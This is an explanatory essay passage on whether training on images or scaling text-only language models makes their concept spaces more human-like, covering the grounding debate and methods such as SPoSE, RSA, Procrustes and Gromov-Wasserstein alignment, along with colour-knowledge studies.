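# Image training versus larger text-only models as routes to human-like concepts

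## What a concept space is and what is in dispute

A concept space represents concepts as points, with more dissimilar concepts farther apart. Psychologists have long built such spaces from people's judgements of similarity. Researchers now also build them for language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and compare them with the human ones. Developers can bring a model's space closer to the human one by training the model on images as well as text, or by making a text-only model larger. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about which approach helps more, and for which kinds of concept.

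Much of the concept of a strawberry is easy to put into words. It is a sweet, red fruit with seeds on the outside, and people eat it with cream. Other parts of the concept come through the senses, such as the particular red, the smell of a ripe strawberry, and the slight roughness of the seeds on the tongue. Words can refer to these too, and anyone who has eaten strawberries knows what they mean. Someone who has only read about strawberries learns that they are red but has to learn what that red looks like some other way.

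A text-only model, which is a language model trained only on text, is in that reader's position for every concept it has. A vision-language model has learned from images together with text, typically pictures with captions. The text-only model lacks grounding, which is a link between a word and sensory or bodily input, beyond the word's links to other words. Philosophers use the term more broadly. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes perceptual grounding, through a body's interaction with the world, from grounding through reliable causal channels and grounding through membership of a community that gives and asks for reasons. Images supply only part of the perceptual kind. A model can learn from a photograph what a strawberry looks like, but it cannot pick or smell the strawberry.

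In a human concept space, strawberry is close to raspberry, further from banana and much further from hammer. Directions in the space may correspond to increases in properties such as sweetness or size.

### Comparing spaces without asking what a model understands

We can compare concept spaces without answering the hard question of whether a language model understands the word "strawberry", or could ever feel anything on reading it. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the reason in 1970. They pointed out that the mind's representation of a square should have more in common with its representation of a rectangle than with that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon, though we shouldn't expect the representation itself to be square. The match worth looking for is between how things relate to one another in the world and how their representations relate to one another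 in the head.

The same reasoning applies to comparing a person with a model. An experimenter asks both how similar a strawberry is to a raspberry, a tomato and a fire engine, and does this for every pair of items. Alternatively, the experimenter shows three items at a time and asks for the odd one out. The experimenter then checks whether the two sets of answers correlate.

Two concept spaces can agree to different degrees. They may share only each item's nearest neighbour, or the rank order of every distance. A space can also lack a whole dimension. For example, a person who sees no colour cannot tell a red strawberry from a green one of the same shape and lightness by eye, so the two would fall on the same point in a space built from that person's visual judgements. A text-only model might lack sensory dimensions in the same way, and comparing its space with a human one can reveal this.

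Comparing similarities between concepts cannot show what, if anything, the concepts are like from the inside. Two systems could agree on every similarity and still differ completely in this respect, just as turning a map upside down leaves the distances between towns unchanged. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the word "understanding" at the outset to avoid verbal disputes, and research on concept spaces can do the same.

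### The argument that words need the senses

The classic statement comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asks readers of *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never gets beyond symbols. In a footnote, he adds that the task would be just as impossible with the entire body of Chinese literature. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, which is not how today's language models work, but the footnote comes close to describing a text-only model.

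Harnad also outlined a solution, in which a learner forms internal analogues of sensory input, picks out the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. A neural network could learn to pick out the features from sensory input paired with names. Training on captioned pictures works in much the same way.

Not every word needs its own sensory links. Once "horse" and "stripes" have theirs, a person can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra they see. Similarly, if image training grounds a few words, text can extend that grounding to many others, perhaps even to words for things no picture shows.

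In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) argued that people think with stored pieces of perception. On his account, attention picks out a component of an experience, such as the red of a strawberry, and memory stores it. The brain later partly reactivates the same sensory areas to think about red things. Barsalou contrasted this with "amodal" symbols, which translate perception into a separate code that no longer resembles it. Such a code need not make the symbol for blue more like the symbol for green than like the symbol for red, just as the word "blue" is no more like "green" than like "red." He classed vectors computed from the contexts of words, the ancestors of today's language models, as amodal.

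The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation (M ⊆ E × I) between expressions (E) and the communicative intents (I) people use them to evoke, where the intents concern something outside language. Their example is a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can stand in for one of them in small talk. When the other person sends instructions for a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus cannot follow them because it does not know which things in the world are coconuts, though it may get by with a vague compliment. A vague reply no longer works when a bear attacks and the same person asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus would do no better if it had listened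 for longer.

They also argue that images add meaning only where something, such as a caption, ties them to words. A model that learned from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, would have no way to answer a question about how many dogs in a photograph are jumping.

It follows that training on images should move a model's concept space towards the human one, especially for visual properties. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They reasoned that any effect of visual training should be clearest in ratings of how much people experience a thing by sight, and in related ratings such as how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The match to human ratings for smell, taste and bodily action should improve little, unless grounding spreads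 by the zebra route.

The three arguments do not depend equally on that prediction. Harnad, like Bender and Koller, is concerned with what connects words to the world. Bender and Koller accept that neural networks learn semantic similarity from text, but regard it as only a weak reflection of meaning, so a text-only model with a perfectly human concept space would not affect their octopus argument. Barsalou's contrast is more vulnerable to such a result because it concerns similarity itself. If a text-only model places blue closer to green than to red, it must have learned the order of the colours through language.

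### The reply from text

The other side thinks this does happen, because people with senses wrote the text and their writing reflects what they saw, touched and tasted.

The fullest version is by Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it, and it would still be a stamp if it were made of glass or consisted of a barcode. A learner that has the relations among "stamp", "payment", "letter" and "delivery" therefore has much of the concept already. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring such relations from text to working out gravity from the movements of the moon, because human concepts produced the text just as gravity produced the movements. They also draw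 on a result about dynamical systems, which is that a record of one changing quantity can sometimes be used to reconstruct the geometry of a system that moves in many dimensions. By analogy, a learner might be able to reconstruct the structure of human thought from text.

The analogy has a limit, because reconstruction works only if the recorded quantity depends on the hidden ones. People often write that strawberries are red and sweet but rarely describe how firmly to hold one. If writing does not vary with a sensory property, a larger model cannot learn more about that property from text than a smaller one can.

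Experiments can measure how much perceptual information text contains. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of writing, and ask how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world a visitor could recover. A text-only model can stand in for the visitor. Its score is a lower bound on the information in the text, because anything the model recovers must have been there, and a better model might recover more. This reasoning holds only for models that have seen no images.

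Some support comes from models that share no training data. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that networks trained only on images and networks trained only on language arrange their inputs in partly matching ways. The match survived changes to an image's appearance but collapsed when an object was removed from the image or the words of the caption were reordered. Text and images therefore lead to a common structure, but that structure seems to concern which things are present and how they relate, so the finding is weaker evidence that text conveys how things look.

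Sceptics also have a reply to the argument from conceptual roles. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) observes that the theory fits logical words best. The rules for using "and" may well exhaust its meaning, because "and", unlike "strawberry", does not refer to anything in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews one answer, that a speaker can borrow reference from a community. People talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having had contact with it, and a model trained on their writing might inherit the connection. Whether or not this answer works, it concerns reference and does not affect the predictions about similarity.

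The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Piantadosi and Hill accept that additional senses enrich a system's concepts, and that models trained on several kinds of input had matched human judgements better than text-only ones. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still holds that language models lack direct sensorimotor grounding, but suggests that language at the scale they are trained on has constraints of its own, which may help explain why they do so much better than expected. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, propose a division that both sides could probably accept. Text contains words and the relations among them, so a model can learn from it which concepts are similar. The reader supplies the sensory content, and a model without senses has to infer it from a concept's neighbours.

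Researchers still dispute how far inference from neighbours can go. On the text view, the remaining gap exists because the models are too small or have seen too little text. It should therefore shrink as models grow, for colours as well as for abstract ideas, and images should add less and less. On the grounding view, larger text-only models should stop improving before they match the human concept space on sensory properties, and a vision-language model of the same size should come closer on the visual ones.

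### Training history, test input and size

It is hard to test these predictions by comparing a text-only model with a vision-language model to see which has the more human concept space, because the two usually differ in training history, test input and size. Training history is what a model learned from. Test input is what it receives during the test: a word, a written description, a colour code or an image. Size covers the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training text and, more loosely, general capability. Capability matters because a better model may simply follow the instructions of a similarity task more reliably.

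In an invented case, people look at photographs of fifty fruits and vegetables and judge how similar they are. A small text-only model does the same task from the names of the items, and its answers correlate with the human ones at 0.50. A vision-language model ten times the size does it from the photographs and reaches 0.70. The result is reported under the headline "Training on images makes concepts more human". Now suppose somebody runs the two conditions the comparison left out.

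| Size | Trained on | Given in the test | Match with people (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Text | Names | 0.50 |
| Large | Text | Names | 0.62 |
| Large | Text and images | Names | 0.63 |
| Large | Text and images | Photographs | 0.70 |

Model size accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 gain, and the photographs in the test account for 0.07. The remaining 0.01 comes from image training changing how the model represents the word "strawberry". Attributing the whole gain to image training, as the headline does, overstates its effect by a factor of twenty. The effects may not separate this neatly in real models, since image training may help a small model more than a large one, but the same mistake is easy to make.

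Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave images of objects to Google's Gemini Pro Vision and written descriptions of those images to OpenAI's text-only GPT-3.5, which cannot process images. The two models differed in developer and training history as well as test input, and the descriptions already put into words some of what their writers saw.

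Holding the test input fixed does not isolate the effect of image training either. Marjieh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, with the company's earlier text-only models, using only written input. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was no larger for colour (a correlation 0.15 higher) than for musical pitch (0.16 higher), and credited richer training text. In the word ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, the advantage was larger for properties more closely tied to vision, and they credited images. The tasks differed, so both explanations could be right. But GPT-4 was also more capable than its predecessors, and Xu and colleagues concede that the effect of visual training is hard to isolate when outsiders know so little about how companies train their models.

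A cleaner design compares a text-only model with a vision-language model built from the same language model. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared such pairs in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* and gave both models in each pair the same sentences and no image. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters. This design keeps size and test input nearly constant while training history varies. However, the vision-language model has had an extra round of training that includes text, so a difference within the pair may come partly from the captions as well as from the pictures.

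## How a concept space is measured and compared with the human one

Comparing a matched pair of models is useful only if the score for human likeness responds to the sensory properties in dispute. Researchers use several human-likeness scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Some scores barely change when a whole sensory dimension is missing.

### The human judgements

Most studies of object concepts take their human concept space from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (2023), Hebart, Contier and colleagues released about 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements that 12,340 people had made online. Each participant saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair.

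The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgements cover only 0.44% of them. Even so, each object appears in about 7,600 judgements on average, alongside many different objects. This variety matters because the third object changes what people attend to. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato shown with a lipstick and a rock. People may pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Few people would think of throwing if asked simply to describe a tomato.

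The photographs had no labels or captions, so people judged the particular tomato in the picture and could see its colour and shape without having to remember them. A text-only model that does the task from words is therefore tested on different input.

### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues introduced a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) to turn such choices into a space. It gives each object *i* a list of numbers, **x**ᵢ, with one number per dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists: multiply their numbers on each dimension, then add up the results. For objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that people judge *i* and *j* the most similar pair is

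P(i, j) = exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)]

The rule gives probabilities because people disagree with one another and the same person may answer differently the next time. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) still uses the rule to build its human space.

Hebart and colleagues started with 90 dimensions full of random numbers. A computer then adjusted the numbers to make this quantity as small as possible:

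−Σ log P(the pair people chose) + λ Σ x

The first sum runs over the judgements and is large when the rule gives a low probability to the pairs people chose. The second sum is the sparsity penalty, which adds up every number in the space, and λ sets its strength. A number stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty, so most objects end up with zero or nearly zero on most dimensions.

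The numbers also cannot be negative, so each dimension measures how much of some property an object has, and two objects don't count as more similar because both lack it. With negative numbers, a lemon and a hammer could count as alike because neither is a vehicle.

Different random starts lead to slightly different spaces, so Hebart and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times, dropped dimensions on which every object scored below 0.1, and kept the run whose dimensions recurred most reliably in the others. That run had 66 dimensions. One of the researchers then looked at the objects and gave each dimension a name, such as "animal-related" or "red".

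### A triplet with and without colour

An invented example space has three dimensions: food, red and vehicle. A strawberry scores (1.5, 1, 0), a lemon (1.5, 0, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1, 1.5). The strawberry and the lemon are both food, which gives them a similarity of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The strawberry and the fire engine are both red, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. The lemon and the fire engine have nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. The exponentials of these three similarities are 9.49, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives the probabilities in the middle column. The right-hand column repeats the calculation without the red dimension.

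| Pair judged most similar | With red | Without red |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and lemon | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Strawberry and fire engine | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Lemon and fire engine | 0.08 | 0.09 |

A model without the red dimension would pair the strawberry with the fire engine less than half as often as people do, but it would still most often pair the strawberry with the lemon, as people do. An experimenter who recorded only whether the model agreed with the majority of people would miss the difference.

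The loss is easier to see when no other property decides the choice. If a hammer, which scores zero on all three dimensions, replaces the lemon, people pair the strawberry with the fire engine with probability 0.58, while a model without red does so at chance, 0.33. A model that lacks colour altogether can therefore still score well over thousands of triplets if colour seldom decides the choice.

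### How many dimensions there are

The number of dimensions found depends on the number of judgements, the method and the items, so 66 should not be taken as the number of dimensions in the human mind. The same method, SPoSE, had found 49 with 1.46 million judgements. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) applied a different method to the full set and needed only 35 to predict held-out choices almost as accurately (63.97%, against 64.12% for SPoSE). In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, judgements of photographs of materials produced 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive".

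A model's SPoSE space can also lack a dimension for a property the model knows about. The property may have determined too few of the model's choices to outweigh the sparsity penalty, or the method may have merged it with another property. For instance, "green" and "plant-related" were mixed in the smaller human dataset but separated in the larger one.

SPoSE's dimensions also vary somewhat between runs. When Zheng and colleagues fitted their 49-dimensional version repeatedly, only about 39 dimensions in one run closely matched one in another. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor that estimates each object's value on each dimension, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. It models the values as two kinds, a narrow "spike" around zero and a wide "slab" of larger values, to separate whether a property applies to an object from how strongly it applies.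 It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have a value that is above zero with at least 95% probability. VICE predicts human choices at least as well as SPoSE, and its dimensions recur more reliably, with a clear advantage when judgements are few.

### Comparing tables of distances

The 66 human dimensions do not match the thousands of numbers inside a language model one to one. According to *Representational geometry*, working out the correspondence would be difficult and would generally require a separate set of data. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this step by comparing the distances between objects within each system. The researcher makes a table for each system, with a row and a column for every object, and each cell records how dissimilar two objects are. The researcher then correlates the two tables, which for 48 objects covers 1,128 pairs.

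*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating the rank order of the two systems' distances, because there is usually no reason to expect the distances themselves to be proportional. In the paper's simulation, the commonly used Spearman correlation gave higher scores to two crude models than to the model that had generated the data. The crude models sorted items into categories and treated many distances as equal. The paper advises using Kendall's τ_A instead when some of the models predict many ties.

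Even with a suitable coefficient, RSA can give a high score to a model that gets only the broad categories right. If the items are animals and vehicles, a model that groups all the animals together and all the vehicles together will correlate well with human judgments, even if it places the dog nearer to the frog than to the wolf. This matters for sensory knowledge because a model can learn from text that a strawberry is a fruit and a fire engine is a vehicle, while the disputed sensory properties are more likely to affect the smaller distances within a category.

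### Laying one space over the other

Procrustes analysis compares the points themselves. It shifts, rotates and rescales the model's space until each object lies as close as possible to the same object in the human space. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, turned the result into a score:

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (squared spread of the human points)

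An R² of 1 means the points coincide, and an R² of 0 is no better than putting every object at the centre of the human space. R² behaves like a squared correlation, so an R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 and is not directly comparable with an RSA score of 0.40.

Both spaces need the same number of dimensions. Studdiford and colleagues chose 128 THINGS objects and found that 30 dimensions covered over 95% of the variation in the objects' positions in the human space. They asked each model which of two objects was more like a third, and used its answers to fit a 30-dimensional space that places objects it judged more similar closer together. They estimated that this would take about 26,900 judgements (128 objects × 30 dimensions × log₂ 128) and collected 35,000 from each model. The human space came from a different method, SPoSE, but a check showed that the two methods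 give comparable structures. Procrustes R² agreed closely with RSA across their models.

Like RSA, the score is not very sensitive to a minor dimension. In the strawberry, lemon and fire engine example, deleting the red dimension leaves an R² of 0.86, because most of the distance between the three objects comes from the food and vehicle dimensions. Cutting the human space to 30 dimensions could weaken the test further if a sensory property lies mostly in the variation left out.

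### Matching without labels

RSA and Procrustes analysis both require knowing which point in each space represents a given object, such as a strawberry. Unsupervised alignment withholds these labels and tests whether the distances between points are enough to match the objects. This is like matching towns on two maps without place names, where a town that is close to one other and far from the rest is easy to find on both.

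The usual method is Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Call the distance between objects *i* and *j* in the human space D_ij, and the distance between objects *k* and *l* in the model's space D′_kl. The method looks for an assignment Γ, in which Γ_ik is the share of human object *i* assigned to model object *k*, that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

The sum covers all combinations of the four objects. If strawberry and raspberry are close together in the human space, an assignment that sends them to two distant points in the model's space adds a large term. Every object must send and receive the same total weight, so the method cannot assign all objects to a single point.

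The researcher then restores the labels and calculates the matching rate, which is the proportion of objects that the method assigned mainly to themselves. For 1,854 objects, random assignment would get about 0.05% right. The category matching rate is more lenient and counts an object as correct if the method assigned it to any object in the right category.

Models with similar RSA correlations can differ widely in how many objects they match to the human space. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared the human THINGS space with image-recognition models, some trained on labelled pictures and others on pictures alone. Most models of both kinds had RSA correlations of around 0.4. In the best alignments, most of the label-trained models matched about 10% of the objects, while none of the picture-only models exceeded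 1.5%. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023), distances in LAB, a standard system of colour coordinates, correlated at 0.71 with people's judgements of 93 colours, but the alignment matched only 4.3% of the colours.

A low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one because the search may have missed a better assignment. The computer cannot try every assignment, so it starts from a random one and improves it in small steps, and it may get stuck before finding the best. Takahashi and colleagues made 500 attempts per model and reported both the attempt with the smallest mismatch in distances and the attempt with the highest matching rate. The 10% figure comes from the highest matching rates. For many of the label-trained models, the attempt with the smallest mismatch did no better than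 chance. The 10% figure is also not strictly unsupervised, because finding the highest matching rate requires the labels, although the researchers allowed for this by making the same selection among random assignments.

Symmetry can also lower the matching rate. If colours lay at equal intervals around a perfect circle, turning the circle by one step would leave every distance the same. The method could then match every colour to its neighbour and score zero even though the two structures were identical. A low matching rate with a high RSA correlation may therefore mean that the model has only the broad categories, that the search failed, or that the space is too symmetrical for distances to identify its points.

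### Asking for ratings directly

People can also rate how similar two things are. Kawakita and colleagues had people rate pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), which fills in the table of distances without any fitting. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 4,278 for 93 colours but about 1.7 million for the THINGS objects.

Alternatively, people rate one item at a time on a named property. Sensorimotor norms, for example, average people's ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and body part. Such ratings are the most direct way to find a missing sensory dimension, because a question about smell is harder to answer from an object's category alone than an odd-one-out question is. However, the researcher has to decide in advance which properties to ask about. Letting people list an object's features removes that restriction,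 but Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people may mention something as specific as "is found in Florida" and leave out "is an animal".

These methods give similar results for people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared feature lists from Dutch-speaking Belgians with odd-one-out-style judgements and pair ratings from Americans. The distances from any two of the methods shared between 72% and 96% of their variation. The test was fairly easy, since the items were 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, which any sensible method will separate. Yet on the same items, the structure recovered from a language model depended much more on the task. A difference between a text-only model that rated pairs and a vision-language model that picked odd ones out could therefore come from the tasks alone.

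### The highest score a model could reach

No model can predict people's choices perfectly if people disagree. In the invented triplet, the best prediction is that people will pair the strawberry with the lemon, and it is right only 72% of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of these limits over many triplets.

Hebart and colleagues estimated the ceiling by giving the same 1,000 triplets to many people and measuring the share who chose the most popular answer for each. The average was about 68%, which is slightly too high because chance partly determines which answer is most popular in a sample. The 66-dimensional human space predicts 64.1% of held-out choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Du and colleagues report this as 95% of the ceiling. Subtracting the 33.3% from both figures first gives about 90%. Studies report both kinds of percentage, and the one without the subtraction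 is always higher.

When the same person saw a triplet twice, the answers were much more consistent, with a ceiling of 86%. Memory may have helped, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, not carelessness. Because the "human" space is an average, a model could resemble one person more closely than its score suggests.

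For RSA, Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower limit on how well a model could match the human data. For the upper limit, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, which gives a figure that is too high because the average includes that person. For the lower limit, they leave that person out of the average, which gives a figure that is too low. If the best model falls below this range, it is missing something that people have in common. If it falls within the range, the data cannot show what it is missing, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that only more data could. Two models within the range may still differ, for example in their colour knowledge, without the test detecting it.

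Models are inconsistent too. Du and colleagues estimated that at most 65.1% of GPT-3.5's choices and 73.8% of Gemini Pro Vision's could be predicted. Noise in a model's answers can make its space look less human than it is, so the more consistent of two models has an advantage even if their concepts are equally close to people's.

### Asking a model or reading its vectors

All these comparisons need a concept space for the model, which researchers commonly build in one of two ways. They can ask the model the same questions they ask people and build the space from its answers. Or they can give the model words or pictures, record the vector (a list of numbers) that the network produces for each one at some stage of processing, and measure the distances between the vectors.

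Asking lets researchers give people and models the same test, and it works for commercial models whose developers do not give access to the vectors. Studdiford and colleagues chose it partly because nobody has a general way to tell which part of a network holds its knowledge of concepts, so it is hard to pick comparable vectors from different models. Unlike answers, vectors do not depend on how well a model follows instructions, but the distances between them may also reflect things that have little to do with the concept, such as how common a word is.

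The choice of method can change which model looks more human. Du and colleagues used both methods on two models with accessible vectors, the text-only Llama 3.1 and the vision-language Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's judgements correlated better with the human similarities (0.70 against 0.51), but Llama 3.1's vectors did slightly better (0.49 against 0.42). Within each model, the two methods agreed only moderately (0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL). Neither comparison isolates the effect of image training.

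Work on analogies suggests why the methods can give different results. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared the information classifiers could extract from models' vectors with the models' own answers. For rhetorical analogies, the vectors of openly available models contained information that the models did not use in their answers. Both methods did about equally badly on analogies between stories. If image training improves a model's similarity judgements but leaves its vectors no closer to the human space, it may have helped the model use what it had already learned from text.

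## How text alone carries information about the senses

Anything a text-only model learns about the senses comes from predicting the next word in written text. Given the start of a sentence, such as "In October the leaves turned", the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word the writer used slightly more probable.

Although nothing in this procedure refers to colour, the model predicts better if it assigns a higher probability to "red", "orange" and "yellow" than to "blue" after a phrase about autumn leaves. Giving the three words similar vectors is an efficient way to do this, because what the model learns from a sentence about orange leaves then also improves its predictions about yellow ones. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors, and words for similar things tend to occur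 in similar contexts because people use them to describe the same parts of the world.

### How orange ends up between red and yellow

Simple counting produces the same effect. This table gives invented counts of how often four colour words occur near five other words in a sample of text.

| | blood | flames | leaves | yolk | sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
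| yellow | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

A common measure of the similarity between two rows, **a** and **b**, is the cosine:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The numerator is the dot product of the two rows, and the denominator is the product of their lengths (the length is the square root of the sum of the squared counts). The cosine is 1 if two colour words occur with the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no neighbours. For red and orange, the dot product is 8×1 + 6×7 + 4×6 = 74 and the lengths are 10.8 and 9.5, so the cosine is 0.72. The cosine is 0.74 for orange and yellow but only 0.37 for red and yellow, so orange lies between the other two. Blue is far from all three, with cosines of 0.16 or less.

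The order reflects what the writers saw, since flames are often orange and yolks usually yellow. But words also occur together for other reasons. If the sample included five mentions of the Red Sea, the cosine between red and blue would rise from 0.12 to 0.52, and red would be closer to blue than to yellow.

Writers also describe relations between sensations, for example when a sunset fades from yellow through orange to red. Some text contains measurements, such as the three numbers web designers use for the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour. Red is (255, 0, 0), yellow is (255, 255, 0) and orange is (255, 165, 0), which is on the line between them. Tuning guides give the frequencies of notes, and recipes give the amounts of sugar and lemon juice in a dessert. A model could memorise such figures without connecting them to anything else it has learned, so a good test of its sensory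 knowledge has to rule out the possibility that it is only reciting them.

### Early tests with colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues looked for colour structure in real text. They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, such as "orange", they averaged the positions of the chips given that name in LAB, a colour space where distances approximate the differences people see. They then took vectors for the same words from three language models, including Google's BERT, averaging each word's vector over the same 366 template sentences, with only the colour word changed.

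They also built a version without a neural network, which scored how often a colour word *w* occurs near another word *c* compared with chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*))]

The pointwise mutual information of two words is positive when they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The table of similarities computed from these scores had a Kendall correlation of up to 0.17 with the LAB table, compared with up to 0.24 for BERT. When the researchers instead fitted a linear map from the vectors to the chips' LAB coordinates, the count-based vectors and BERT's did almost equally well. A program that only counts neighbouring words can therefore recover much of the colour structure in text.

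The match was coarse. Violet was close to purple, lavender and pink in both spaces, but the order of distances within such clusters was not consistently the same. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suspect this is because warm colours more often belong to objects people care about, and cool ones to backgrounds. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched worse, and words that describe a wide range of things matched better. Plain statements of the form "The banana is yellow" gave no detectable advantage. In preliminary tests, two models trained on pictures or video as well as text gave much the same results as the text-only models.

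In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed OpenAI's text-only GPT-3 a list of colour codes with their names, covering the basic colours and various reds. They then asked it to name the codes of colours that were not on the list, such as navy blue. Tables of colour codes and names are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have remembered the answers. They therefore ran a second version in which they rotated the whole set of codes, which gave every colour the wrong code but kept the distances between colours. In a third version, they assigned the names to codes at random.

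GPT-3 named 23% of the new colours correctly with the true codes, 21% with the rotated codes and 11% with the random ones. No web page lists the rotated codes, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. It must have used relations between colours that it had learned from text, and a few examples were enough to attach those relations to unfamiliar numbers. This resembles the zebra argument, in which a few grounded words support many others. GPT-3 still missed most of the colours, even under lenient scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor, named at most 11% correctly, even with the true codes.

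### Concepts derived from definitions

Both studies tested models now several generations old, and only on a few narrow domains. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger text-only model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, on all 1,854 THINGS objects. The researchers used definitions because a bare word such as "bat" can be ambiguous. Each example in the prompt gave a definition, an arrow and the word defined, and the prompt ended with a new definition and an arrow. With 24 examples, Llama supplied the right word 89% of the time. The researchers treated the vector at the final arrow, just before Llama produced the word, as Llama's concept of the object.

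These vectors contained much ordinary knowledge about objects. When the researchers assigned each of 962 objects to the category whose average vector was most similar, they got 91% right. They also tested 52 scales, such as the size of animals. For each scale, they gave Llama the two extremes (such as an ant and a whale) and measured where the other items fell on the line between them. The resulting order had a correlation above 0.5 with human ratings on 48 of the scales, and the median was 0.82.

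Llama did less well on the odd-one-out judgements. Similarities between its vectors predicted 52.4% of individual human choices, which is 56% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, got 30% of the way.

To find where the errors lay, the researchers removed each of the 66 human dimensions in turn, measured how much this changed the predicted choice on each triplet, and grouped the triplets by the dimension that mattered most. Llama failed most often when people had chosen by colour. The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white, followed by dimensions for texture and shape. The colour dimensions were also the hardest to predict from Llama's vectors, while "animal-related" and "food-related" were among the easier ones. The predictions still beat chance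 on every dimension, so the vectors contained some information about colour.

The grounding view predicts this pattern, but part of it may arise because people saw photographs while Llama read definitions. The definition of a raincoat does not mention yellow, so even a sighted person who had only read it would not match a yellow raincoat with a lemon. A fairer test of colour knowledge would compare Llama with people who read the same definitions.

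### Asking a text-only model to see or hear

The test input can also be too sparse to bring out what a model has learned. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave captions of pictures and sounds to Qwen3, a family of text-only models from Alibaba. They asked the model to imagine either seeing or hearing what each caption described. The model then wrote about 100 words, and the researchers averaged its vectors over that text. The instruction changes what the model writes, and each new word becomes part of the input for the next, but the model's parameters stay the same.

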